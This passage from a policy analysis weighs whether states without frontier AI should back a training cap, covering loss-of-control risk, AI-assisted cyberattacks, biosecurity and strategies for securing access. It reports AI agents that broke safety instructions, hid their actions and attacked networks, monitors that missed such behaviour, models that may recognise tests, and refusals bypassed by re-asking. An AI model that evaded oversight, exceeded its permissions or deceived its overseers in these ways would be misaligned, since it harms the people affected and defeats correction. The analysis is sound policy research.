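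The panel's default explanation is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. If that were the full explanation, better security would fix the problem and a cap would add little. The panel's more serious concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. Such an agent might understand a safeguard and plan around it, so nobody can be sure that safeguards designed today would work. Anthropic's four cases don't show this kind of scheming, but they do show models doing harm that nobody had asked for.

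The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable either. Its most useful finding for states without frontier models is that a local failure could spread across national borders, which may make AI safety a matter of collective security. That gives these governments a recognised reason to take part in decisions about how foreign companies train and contain their models. The panel points to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, none of which requires a training cap.

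### Why METR thinks the risk is low for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised the rating after the incidents to reflect uncertainty, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported the old one.

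Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that judgement for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, but mainly because those models had limited capabilities, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

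METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as capability does unless safeguards improve quickly. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) says the UN panel estimated in its first report, in July, that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold in a year. METR is reassured only by limited capability, so its reasoning is a fairly good argument for a cap, which would keep capability limited.

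A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. It again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, and the redaction may even be a safety measure, but a foreign ministry still has to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

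Governments know even less about other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from agents used inside AI companies, but only at four that had agreed to take part (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), none of which is Chinese.

### What to cap, and whether anyone can measure it in advance

A cap against loss of control could target several abilities. One is self-copying, which researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation. This is a system's ability to acquire computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. The table gives a rough judgement of how measurable this and the other main candidates are.

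| Ability | In a finished model | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained autonomous action | Fairly well, by the length and difficulty of the tasks it completes | A rough forecast from past trends |
| Self-copying | Partly, by testing each step separately in a sealed environment | A guess from trends in autonomy and hacking skill |
| Evading oversight | Poorly, because a model may recognise that it is being tested | Almost nothing |
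| Automated AI research | Poorly, because leading models pass most of the tests | A rough forecast, mostly from developers' private data |

Automated AI research belongs on the list because a harmless system could help build a dangerous successor. This argument and the case against superintelligence both support capping it. By early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace its junior researchers, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records.

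Evading oversight is harder to measure, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of the behaviour in the summer's incidents. The company later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

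Barnett concedes that nobody knows before a system is trained what abilities it will have. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Inspectors would therefore have to enforce a limit on computation, whatever ability a treaty named.

The amount of computation used to train a system is a reasonable guide to what it could do but a poor guide to how it will behave. Mythos 5 did much worse than Anthropic's newer models in the simulated attack, and the size of its training run would not have predicted that. A cap on training computation would limit the damage a badly behaved system could do, but it would not make bad behaviour rarer, and it would block some large models that would have behaved well.

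The right level for a cap depends on which accidents a government wants to prevent. Existing models caused the incidents of 2026, so a cap meant to prevent similar ones would have to sit below today's frontier, and it would come too late for models already trained. Better-sealed test environments would be a much cheaper remedy. A cap meant to prevent an irreversible escape could sit near the size of today's largest training runs, if METR is right about current models. MIRI proposes a far stricter cap because it does not want to rely on such judgements.

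Barnett argues for acting at the training stage because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no one has found a way to prove to another state that a developer has deleted every copy. If a dangerous system were already copying itself, the remedies could be nearly as harmful as the system. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme measures, including shutting down the global internet and destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and doubts that even these would be sure to work. An internet shutdown would hurt every connected country, whether or not its government had agreed to it.

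### How much the probability matters

Estimates of the danger differ partly because they concern different systems. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and think it would probably lead to human extinction. Anthropic rates the risk from its July models as low, which is compatible with that view because it concerns existing models rather than superintelligence. It is harder to resolve disagreements about the systems in between, and about how much warning people would get before a system became too capable to stop.

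A government doesn't need to settle this, but it does need to judge how bad the accident would be. Suppose a cap cost a country 0.5% of its income each year in forgone growth. If a runaway system would cost it a fifth of one year's income, the cap would have to lower the annual chance of that disaster by 2.5 percentage points to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect. If the disaster would halve the country's income for ten years, a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the case for a cap depends on a real chance of catastrophe, because the prospect of more incidents like those of 2026 would justify better security and very little else.

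### Whether developers will be careful enough by themselves

Developers have strong reasons of their own to prevent these failures. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's own network before they reached anyone else's. The company then locked away the prototype and imposed controls that slow its research. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble. Customers also want tools that follow instructions. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota observe that more controllable AI should spread faster, and that a serious accident could turn the public against the technology, much as Three Mile Island turned Americans against nuclear power.

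By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all backed the idea of slowing down until safety work could catch up. A government could reasonably conclude that the companies already want what a cap would achieve.

A company can lose no more than its own value, but the damage from a runaway system can exceed that. If one disabled the payment systems of twenty countries, its developer could go bankrupt and still pay for only a small part of the harm. The US government would have to answer to American voters and courts, and need not give the same weight to a hospital in Dhaka. The gap between the developer's losses and the total harm matters most in the rare disasters that non-frontier states have most reason to fear. It matters little in small accidents, because the developer loses almost as much as anyone else.

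Competition weakens the developers' caution further. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and the decision to go ahead may fall to whichever developer thinks the danger is smallest. Barnett expects the temptation to go ahead to be especially strong for systems that automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious. Competitive pressure helps explain why Anthropic argues for coordinated, verifiable pacing instead of slowing down alone.

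### A government that doubts the danger

Many governments will think a severe loss of control is too unlikely to plan around. To them, a cap would seem to bring no benefit while slowing progress in medicine and farming and possibly taking away their right to train large models of their own. The argument that no state gains from a runaway system won't persuade a government that doesn't expect one. The UN panel's point that uncertainty doesn't prove safety won't persuade it either, because uncertainty also doesn't prove danger.

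Canada, which hosts no frontier developer, has at least examined the possibility of losing control of AI. In March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security for about 30 people, including intelligence officials and AI researchers. One scenario was a superintelligence that nobody could control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's workshop report includes a proposal to prevent anyone from building human-level or superhuman AI until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. It adds that if the leading powers refuse to cooperate, other governments should lay the groundwork for an agreement those powers could join later. These ideas do not bind the Canadian government, but the workshop shows that security officials can discuss loss of control as a practical problem.

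A doubtful government could also support less demanding steps that keep a cap possible. Barnett recommends tracking AI chips, requiring developers to report incidents and dangerous abilities, and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these duties would fall on the countries that host the developers and the chips. The steps would also give a government such as Indonesia's some evidence to test its doubts, and it would lose almost nothing if those doubts proved right.

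## The case for capping capabilities that help attackers

Even a government that doubts AI will ever escape human control can see that people use it in cyberattacks. In October 2026 attackers compromised the European Commission, reportedly with Artex, a tool that runs AI agents to test a network's defences and that hackers have adopted. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

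Misuse is therefore the most immediate danger for states without frontier models. A cap might still be the wrong response, because defenders use the same skills as attackers, and these states may want the capability more than a limit on it.

### Why these states may be hit early

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Carnegie Endowment researcher Anton Leicht argues that misuse may do its earliest and worst damage in middle powers. Their people are rich enough to be worth robbing or blackmailing. Their governments have paid less attention to AI than Washington has, so they may not put defences in place in time.

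Many of their systems are also old and badly maintained. Britain has a capable cyber agency, yet according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed, and the agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An attack can harm a country without targeting it. In 2017 a hacking group's self-spreading program reached more than 200,000 computer systems around the world and disrupted hospitals across England by accident. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) uses that case to show how a small attack can escalate, and adds that most governments now lack the data and tools to prepare for the next one because only a few have access to the most powerful models.

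Leicht doubts that even the EU, which can order a model off its market, would enforce anything burdensome, because an American developer could ask its own government for help. Foreign customers have little power even when they have a contract. In 2026 Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk in an American court. Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that a foreign military relying on the company's models would have no comparable recourse if Washington cut off its access.

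Leicht offers no count of attacks to support this prediction. The United States also has many rich targets and old software, and it may well be hit first. But there is reason to worry about these states even if they aren't hit first, because an American bank under attack can turn to the company that built the model or to a government that tested it, while a bank in Lima may be able to do neither.

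### How well current models attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' attacking skill partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network with 32 steps from entry to the final goal. A human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026.

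AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which follows many of the recommended defences and has no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in every run that finished, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and that its fastest run took just over five hours and about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to hold for much longer.

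AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not get the same help. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration as a caveat. Still, the speed of improvement is hard to dismiss. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released soon afterwards beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

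Real attackers lag some way behind the laboratory results. The NCSC found that the attackers it has observed exploit only familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, and that their tools do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. AI makes their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attacks are also noisy and so easy to detect for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen, so the present harm comes mostly from neglected maintenance. The Zero Energy results suggest that maintenance alone may not be enough once attackers have models that good.

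### Attackers and defenders need the same skill

Suppose Peru's tax office runs a payments system that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago. A strong AI model can read the code and find a flaw in an hour. An attacker then needs only a program that exploits it. The tax office has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, schedule downtime, and install the new version in every branch. AI speeds up the search equally for both sides, but it helps less with the rest of the defender's work.

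In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, similarly expects attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But defenders have an advantage if they get the model first, because they can look for flaws before anyone else does.

Access to the best models was very uneven in the spring of 2026. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other unnamed organisations. The US government and AISI also had access. Anthropic later offered it to the EU, and OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chatham House observes that the rest of the world was left out and most governments and central banks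 could come to depend on American companies for their security.

Some of the benefit reaches the excluded countries anyway. If an American company repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, Peru's tax office gets the repair with its next update. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and attacks had not risen comparably as of September. But American companies are not looking for flaws in the tax office's own payments system. A state needs its own access for the software that only it uses, which often includes the systems that hold its tax, health and identity records.

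A state excluded from a frontier model loses the head start over attackers that early access would give it. When an open model of similar strength appears, Peru can download it, but criminals can do so the same day. Until then, a hostile government or someone with stolen access might have the capability while Peru does not.

Peru might be safer in the short run if nobody had AI that finds software flaws, because a country that repairs its systems slowly loses when both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. Chatham House thinks defence will take years to catch up with the threat. Over a longer period the balance could reverse, since a company that checks its code with the best model before selling it leaves fewer flaws for others to find. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports on an August open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic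 and others wrote that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and urged them to use this "defenders' window" before attacks multiplied. Some signatories sell these models, but their point about old weaknesses is sound. A permanent cap on cyber skill would leave many of those weaknesses in place for patient human hackers to find.

A temporary cap makes more sense than a permanent one if governments use the time to make repairs. It would also have to start before attackers got the capability that governments were worried about.

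### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Defenders need time most in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods.

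On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but said they did not consider these an immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that one of the agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. This encryption is meant to withstand quantum computers, and it uses different mathematics that does not share the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI made their own statement on 5 December.

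Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that it was new and valid, but referred questions to the NSA about who had made it and why the details were secret. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, also reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies and has the best-known government laboratory for testing AI, yet it depended on the United States to tell it that some of its encryption was weaker than it had thought. A government without such an alliance may have learned of it from the news.

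There is good reason for secrecy here. Anthropic published its earlier attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, in July, but *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that the attack did not affect any system in use. Publishing an attack on live systems would help whoever could exploit it fastest. Any government can also use the public advice to start moving to the new standards without knowing which old algorithm is at fault.

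But a government that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't repair its most exposed systems first. It also has to trust the NSA, an American agency that intercepts foreign communications and could gain if other countries are slow to make repairs. There is no public evidence that the NSA is exploiting these weaknesses, but countries such as Brazil and Indonesia have no way to check.

A cap might have delayed the discovery of these weaknesses, though it would not have removed them. The delay would have been valuable because Britain doesn't plan to finish moving even its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027, but few governments could match that. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong objection to one country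 slowing down alone. It is much weaker against a cap that also binds adversaries, though it would still apply to any that cheated.

### Biological weapons are different

A person can know how to make a dangerous virus without knowing how to stop it. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Countries without vaccine factories wait longest, as many poor countries did in 2021. AI may help scientists design vaccines and detect outbreaks, but those tasks don't require a model that will guide a beginner through making a pathogen. A state would therefore lose much less defensive benefit by capping that ability than by capping the ability to find software flaws.

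The evidence that AI gives beginners this kind of help is much thinner than the evidence on hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to learn five tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off.

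Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no significant difference to the main result. But the AI group got further through the procedures, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

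The trial gives some reassurance about the models of 2025, but less than the headline figures suggest. So few people finished that the trial would have missed a real doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and kept the tasks separate, so finishing them did not prove that anyone could run a whole project. These simplifications make the low completion rates more reassuring, but the models tested predate the large improvements of 2026.

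Newer results come mostly from work done on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. The review also finds that AI agents outperformed the median expert on several tasks, including getting past DNA suppliers' order screening. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection compares its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as a planning aid for beginners and concludes that neither gives material help towards a biological weapon. The test covered a single pathogen, involved no laboratory work and had few participants, one of whom was a large outlier.

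A careful government would conclude that AI already helps with planning a biological attack, but that nobody has shown it helps much with the laboratory work. It could still decide to limit AI's capabilities in biology, because an epidemic would cross its borders wherever it started, and a limit would hardly hinder its own defenders. Biology is therefore a better candidate for a misuse cap than hacking, even though the current evidence of danger is weaker.

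### Why a training cap is a blunt tool

A training cap would come too late for models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, are already public. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. The best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round the refusals by asking a few more times. A long run on a cyber range cost an estimated $1.19 with that model, against about $85 with the older closed models in AISI's comparison.

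Results on The Last Ones show how fast a capability can spread. Three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release the weights. Kimi K3 is still a much weaker attacker than the best American models. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while they reached step 28.5. In 41 tests of exploit writing, it never took full control of the target, while they did so in about 20. These figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

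If the lag of four to seven months held, an open model to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, so a match could take longer. Even a year would be very little time to negotiate a treaty. A cap could still stop attackers from getting anything better than the models of 2026, and that would matter more if capability kept doubling every few months.

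A cap would also miss part of what makes attacks better, because Artex and similar tools get more out of existing models without a large training run. The cap would limit a model's size regardless of its purpose. A company could not claim an exemption for a large medical or translation model by arguing that it was useless to hackers, because a large general model learns many skills at once.

### Access controls, release rules and money for defence

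Other measures target misuse more directly. They differ mainly in how much they cost defenders and whose consent they need.

| Measure | Effect on attackers | Effect on defenders | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Keep current models, get no stronger ones | The same | The US and China |
| Access controls | Lose easy use of the best closed models | Approved users get a head start | Developers and the US government |
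| Rules on releasing weights | Cannot download the most dangerous new models | Lose strong models they could run privately | Mainly China, where the leading open models come from |
| Money for defence | Find fewer easy targets | Stronger systems | Nobody else's |

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that, as OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it judged that the model had reached its "critical" threshold for cyber capability and at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. For a non-frontier state, such access controls are better than a cap if its hospitals and central bank are among the trusted users and worse if they are not, but the state does not decide whether they are included. Access decisions can also change quickly, as when a US order cut foreign access in June 2026. Gupta also warns that a supplier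 could apply less visible pressure by slowing the service or quietly substituting an older model.

Rules on releasing weights would address the problem that access controls leave open, by letting companies train large models but stopping them from publishing those that passed a set level of danger. The level would have to be absolute. Reflection tested Beam against Kimi K3 to judge how much risk releasing Beam would add, which is a reasonable approach for one company. But if every developer did the same, each could truthfully say that its model added little to what people could already download, and the danger would rise slightly with each release.

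Such rules would also have disadvantages for non-frontier states. Open models are cheap, a supplier can't withdraw them, and a government can run them without sending its data abroad. For a state that the US government doesn't trust, they may be the only strong models available. For cyber defence, that state might reasonably prefer open release, despite its dangers, to a rule that left the best tools with American companies and their chosen partners.

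Governments can fund defence without anyone's permission. Leicht argues that middle powers will have to rely on this, because they can't regulate the models and harmful capabilities will probably spread anyway. He especially wants them to speed up defensive technologies, and sees Europe's rearmament as an opportunity to do so. The NCSC found that good practice would prevent nearly all current attacks, which suggests that initial spending would help a lot. It would help less against a model that can break into a well-defended network like Zero Energy, so governments would still need access to strong models to test their systems.

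In biology, spending takes longer to protect a country, and money alone cannot end an epidemic once it has started. Rules on release are a better fit there. A vaccine laboratory could apply for supervised access to a model with dangerous biological skills, and few others have a good reason to want one. A state without frontier models could support such a rule without giving up much that it needs, whereas a training cap low enough to provide the same protection would also take away the models that its own defenders use.

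## The case for seeking access and resilience instead of a cap

Several writers think middle powers should use little or none of their influence to limit what the United States and China build. Most of them accept that AI could be very dangerous. But a government can ask Washington for only so many favours, and these writers expect a country to suffer sooner from lacking good AI than from the absence of a cap.

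### Why being left behind might be the greater danger

Leicht addresses this argument to people who work on AI safety. He thinks advocates in middle powers have lost influence by asking their governments to give up national advantages for the good of the world. He doubts that outsiders could change how the superpowers develop AI, so he wants these advocates to help governments deal with its effects by defending against misuse, protecting their economies, and keeping sudden shifts in power from setting off wars.

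Leicht's economic worry is largely about taxes. If AI took over much of the office work in the United States, the government could tax the AI companies and support the people who lost their jobs. If the same systems took over office work in Germany, much of the money would go to California, and the German government could do little about it. Leicht thinks Europeans can still joke about growing three percentage points a year more slowly than the US, but that a gap of ten points would be existential. Over ten years, a three-point gap would increase the ratio of the American economy to Germany's by about a third, while a ten-point gap would multiply it by about two and a half.

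Making AI safe would not close that gap. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that the better AI goes for the countries that build it, the further the others could fall behind. Life in those countries might stay comfortable and even improve slowly. But their exports would buy a shrinking share of what the leaders produce, and they would find it harder to refuse a dominant power that wanted a military base or a piece of their territory.

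Governments that protect domestic AI companies could make their other industries less competitive. Suppose Italy made its machine builders use an Italian model that was weaker than the American one. Their costs would rise, so they would ask for protection from foreign competitors, and soon the firms that buy their machines would ask for it too. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries and reopened successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time, which few middle powers are doing today.

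This argument depends on how much better the best models are than slightly older ones. Leicht's strongest examples are contests such as cyber defence and financial trading, where a model is good enough only if it matches the opponent's. The argument is weaker elsewhere. In Reed's interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht concedes that learning of a new material a few months late hardly matters when a factory needs two years to start making it. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* advises Britain and Canada to leave frontier AI to others and use narrower AI in farming, shipbuilding and health care.

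### How a country might get access and keep it

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) describe adoption as the AI race in which middle powers can still compete and even lead. A country does well by integrating imported frontier AI into its government and economy better than others do. It would need to secure lasting guarantees of access, reform its public services so that AI can do useful work in them, hold some part of the world economy that AI makes more valuable, and support its citizens as income moves from wages to profits and from home to abroad. Leicht and Ball admit that none of these problems has a comfortable answer.

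Leicht proposes securing access by building data centres for American companies. In return, the host country would demand that any model sold in the US also be sold there. He prefers contracts with companies to treaties with the US government because an unrelated quarrel can wreck a treaty. A company with billions of dollars of chips in France, however, has a reason to lobby for its French customers.

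To stay valuable, a country would keep hold of what becomes scarce when intelligence is cheap. This includes the machines and memory needed for AI chips, as well as drug factories and clinical trials, because medicines invented by AI must still be tested and made. Leicht wants governments to screen foreign investment in such firms, in case an American buyer recognizes their future value first. He would also make it easier for employers to dismiss workers while funding retraining and generous temporary benefits, as Denmark does, so that people can move quickly into work that AI does badly.

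Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, doubts that such bargains would last. A German manufacturer that built an American model into its factories would expose its designs, prices and customer contracts to that model. After a few years the firm could hardly switch, so the supplier could demand a larger share of the profits, regardless of the original contract. European firms made the same mistake when they built businesses on American search engines and app stores and expected fair terms. Caffarra does not propose a cap either. She wants Europe to ask who owns the infrastructure, and she sees an alternative in open models, many of them Chinese, which have moved closer to the frontier.

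The American order that cut off foreign users in June 2026 supports her doubts. A country that hosted a large share of Anthropic's computing might have won an exemption, but no contract with Anthropic could have prevented the order.

Leicht thinks the only real insurance against access failing is a frontier model that allied democracies build together. In June he put the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford that between them. According to a University of Oxford page, a similar multinational project could make mid-sized economies a third voice between the superpowers. But Leicht's project would need about three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American coding agents, and the US could withhold both. He doubts that any treasury would pay for it.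 The project would also add a competitor to the race that supporters of a cap want to stop.

### Specialising, aligning and pooling

Chatham House recommends different strategies for different countries because they have different things to offer. The Netherlands can specialise because ASML already dominates lithography. A country without such a firm would have to guess which components the industry will need in the 2030s.

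The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the US, giving up hope of full independence in exchange for American models and a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. Alignment brings advanced AI quickly but leaves the junior partner few options if the US changes course. When the stake is superintelligence, this strategy is called the Vassal's Wager. Japan hedges instead by combining American chips and cloud services with its own Japanese-language models, which leaves it freer but requires money and skill.

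Governments can also pool their AI resources. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls on Britain to advance such cooperation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has the more detailed plan, which it calls modular sovereignty. Governments would share whatever requires scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, while each kept control of how it used the results. The coalition would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports instead of trying to match the US. Buyers in those sectors may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

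Brookings thinks government purchasing could provide much of the demand. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that to shared AI projects would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money offered in the European Commission's July 2026 tender for large AI data centres. Binding orders would matter more than declarations. Airbus had launch customers and a company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at a shared cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a rival to the American providers.

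Even so, Brookings estimates that a credible effort would take several hundred billion dollars, far more than current European programmes provide. The effort would also depend on American hardware. Noetra, for example, a Japanese project that Brookings regards as a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

Pooling might also anger Washington. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter warning that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The letter was aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, and the department may never have sent it. But its wording was broad enough to cover a coalition of allies, so these strategies may provoke the same confrontation that makes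 a cap look unattractive.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The best strategy depends on how AI develops, and no government knows that yet. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) therefore sort the possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by what they call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

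They call the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". In this future, huge amounts of computing drive rapid gains, and the leading laboratories learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The US keeps its lead in chips and moves further ahead of China. It then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems from foreigners. For this world, they advise holding a position in the supply chain that the US needs, or creating some other dependence so that cutting off access would hurt the US.

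The names of the other three scenarios suggest where they fall and which strategies fit them:

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Strategy that fits | Would a cap serve better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Put cheap models to work widely | No |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargain for a place in the top tier | Probably not |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reform the economy and the state quickly | Perhaps, to gain time |
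| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something the US needs | Yes, for most states |

When AI progress is slow, a cap does little for states without frontier models. If cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, a country such as Brazil can use them and has time to fix what goes wrong. If cheap models are much worse, Brazil has a real grievance about access, but the systems it lacks are not improving fast enough to threaten its independence soon.

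The case for a cap is harder to judge when progress is fast and other developers are close behind the leaders. Everyone, including criminals, soon gets whatever the leaders build. A cap on the leaders would slow this down and give governments time to repair their software and retrain workers. It would also delay the benefits, and many developers would be close enough to the limit to need monitoring. A government that could reform quickly might prefer not to have a cap.

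The case for a cap is strongest in Chokepoint World, because most states hold no chokepoint. Peru and Kenya have nothing OpenAI needs that it cannot get elsewhere. The Netherlands does, but its advantage lasts only until the US finds a substitute, and better AI might help the US find one sooner. One country is also more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage in this world than in the others. A cap would stop that country's lead from growing, but the US would have the most to lose by accepting one.

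Current evidence suggests fast progress and a fairly small gap. AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months in cyber skills and that the lag was shrinking, which supports Caffarra over Leicht, who expects it to grow. But if progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, so a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about two to three times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks four to eleven times as long. Faster progress could therefore lead to the Chokepoint scenario even if the lag in months stayed the same.

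A large gap would not necessarily lead to exclusion. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a superpower can benefit from a military system while keeping it secret, but gains from an economic lead only by spreading the technology through its own economy and preferably its allies'.

The Carnegie paper recommends that governments hedge against the most dangerous outcomes rather than bet on a single scenario. It describes chokepoints as valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the riskiest ones. A government could reasonably treat preparations for a cap as one such hedge.

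### Forethought's plan to bargain with the US

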